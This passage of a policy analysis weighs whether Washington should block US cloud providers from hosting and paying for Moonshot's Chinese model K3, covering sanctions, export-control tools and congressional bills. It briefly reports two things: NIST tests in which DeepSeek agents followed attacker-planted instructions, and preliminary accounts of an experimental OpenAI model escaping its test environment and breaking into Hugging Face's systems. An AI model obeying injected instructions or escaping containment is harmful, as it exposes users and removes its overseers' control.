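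People often confuse these lists with the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military. In June that list included Alibaba, a Moonshot investor. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* notes that being listed does not freeze a company's assets or put it on the Entity List.

#### Commerce's power over technology transactions

The Commerce Department can also use its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules to block deals in technology supplied by companies from a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. These rules fit a cloud deal best because Commerce can limit an order to one product or one kind of contract.

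Commerce used this power against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in June 2024. It banned new sales in the United States and, about three months later, software updates. People could legally keep using the copies they had. An order against Moonshot could similarly end commercial hosting and payments while leaving existing downloads legal.

The ICTS rules define a transaction broadly enough to include the mere use of a technology, so Commerce could try to go further and ban self-hosted copies. But these rules also rest on IEEPA, so Harrell's doubts would apply to them too.

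Commerce can approve a deal with conditions instead of blocking it. It could let Amazon sell K3 if Moonshot never saw customers' prompts and an American firm did the audits. Amazon already promises not to share prompts with developers, so it would lose little by agreeing.

### What the government had done by December 2026

Before K3 came out, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

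*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Moonshot was not among the seven companies added in November, and no sanctions against it were publicly known in early December.

Bessent's threat does not seem to have deterred cloud providers. If the Chinese reports from September are right, Amazon began sharing K3 revenue with Moonshot two months after he made it. With a usage-based payment, a ban would cost Amazon little in fees, but Amazon would still have to help customers who had built products on K3.

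#### The November chip rule

The US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closed a gap that had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them, and led Moonshot to scrap its Indonesian deal.

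The rule doesn't seem to cover ordinary hosting of K3 for American customers. When a US hospital sends K3 a document through Bedrock, Amazon is supplying computing power to the hospital, not to Moonshot.

The legal position could change if Moonshot took its payment in computing capacity, which its licence would allow. If Amazon owed Moonshot $10 million and paid in chip time at $4 per chip-hour, Moonshot would receive 2.5 million hours, or about 285 chips running for a year. Amazon would be supplying a Chinese developer directly, and the rule might apply if the amount counted as significant. Moonshot could therefore use American chips to reach customers but would have trouble using them to train its next model.

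#### Bills in Congress

Congress could go further than the president, because it wrote the information exception and can pass a law that overrides it. It did this with TikTok in 2024, when it passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The government's main justification was the data that TikTok collected from Americans. That justification would be weaker for K3, because a cloud that runs the model on its own machines need not send any customer data to Moonshot.

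Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could cover downloads as well as contracts. The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries, with some exceptions, but cloud providers could still sell K3 to private companies. Zhou lists procurement bans among the main ways Washington is restricting Chinese models instead of imposing a general ban.

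### Should the government restrict Chinese models?

#### The case for restriction

The intellectual-property argument applies most directly to a revenue share. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to theft through distillation. An essay in Just Security quotes him in support of a gradual escalation through the Entity List and a new sanctions order. If the accusation that Moonshot built K3 partly from Fable's outputs is true, a cloud deal would pay Moonshot for selling those outputs back to Americans.

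Others worry about dependence. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes China's reliance on foreign cloud computing as a weakness that the United States has not fully used. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecom business, whose customers came to depend on its equipment. But a cloud provider can replace a model more easily than a phone company can replace its network, and Azure and Bedrock offer several alternatives to K3.

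The evidence for the security concern is better, but most of it is about DeepSeek. The US standards agency NIST found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In another test, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* warns that these results apply only to the versions NIST tested. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) cited CrowdStrike's finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs.

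Any similar weaknesses in K3 would exist whether or not the host pays Moonshot, so blocking the payments would punish Moonshot without making a hospital's copy any safer. To make that copy safer, the government would have to restrict use of the model, and its legal position is weakest there.

#### The case against

Opponents of a ban mostly argue that it would raise costs for American companies and weaken competition. Nearly 200 US start-ups asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive also opposed a ban, which is unsurprising because Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) in July that he did not support a ban. His position is more telling because OpenAI would gain from losing a cheap competitor.

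A security incident that summer gave opponents of a ban another example. According to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated using a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. An article in Lawfare quotes the company's statement that this took hours instead of the usual days, and concludes that an outright ban makes no sense. A ban on payments alone, however, would still have allowed Hugging Face to use the model this way.

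The Atlantic Council also asks how a ban would treat a model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Someone could rename a fine-tuned copy of K3, and officials would then have to prove where it came from. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. The big cloud providers are an obvious place to apply them because there are few of them and they advertise what they sell.

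Some writers would test models instead of banning them by origin. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) favours mandatory safety testing for every model, Chinese or American. Daniel Remler, also writing in Just Security, proposes measurable standards with targeted restrictions, and expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Either approach would let a cloud provider sell K3 if the model passed. Both would address the security concern more directly than blocking payments, but would not settle the dispute over distillation.

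Sanctions could also derail planned talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety, according to analysts cited in Calcalist's *U.S. sanctions threat against Moonshot AI clouds planned China safety talks*.

#### Chinese views of the deal

Chinese state media presented the talks as a defeat for American policy. In Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said a deal would bring a Chinese model into mainstream American sales channels as a "rule-setter" for the first time, but he expected difficult negotiations over data and token counting. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, took the cloud companies' willingness to negotiate as proof of K3's "irreplaceable value". That claim goes too far, because GLM-5.3 had by then matched K3's score on Artificial Analysis's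 index.

Chinese commentators have also criticised their own industry. An essay republished by the business site Huxiu accuses Anthropic of grouping breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' data under the label "distillation attack" to win support for new US laws. But it also calls the founders of China's AI companies technically clever but politically foolish for underestimating how a commercial dispute could become a national-security case. The essay argues that ByteDance avoided the problem by forbidding distillation, having learned from its experience with TikTok. Moonshot wants both foreign customers and foreign investors, and the essay argues that wanting either leaves a company exposed even if it never distils.

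The Chinese government could also limit what Moonshot can sell. Lawfare mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. Beijing could not recall K3 or K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, but such controls could stop Moonshot from supplying the later versions that a cloud provider would expect under a long contract.
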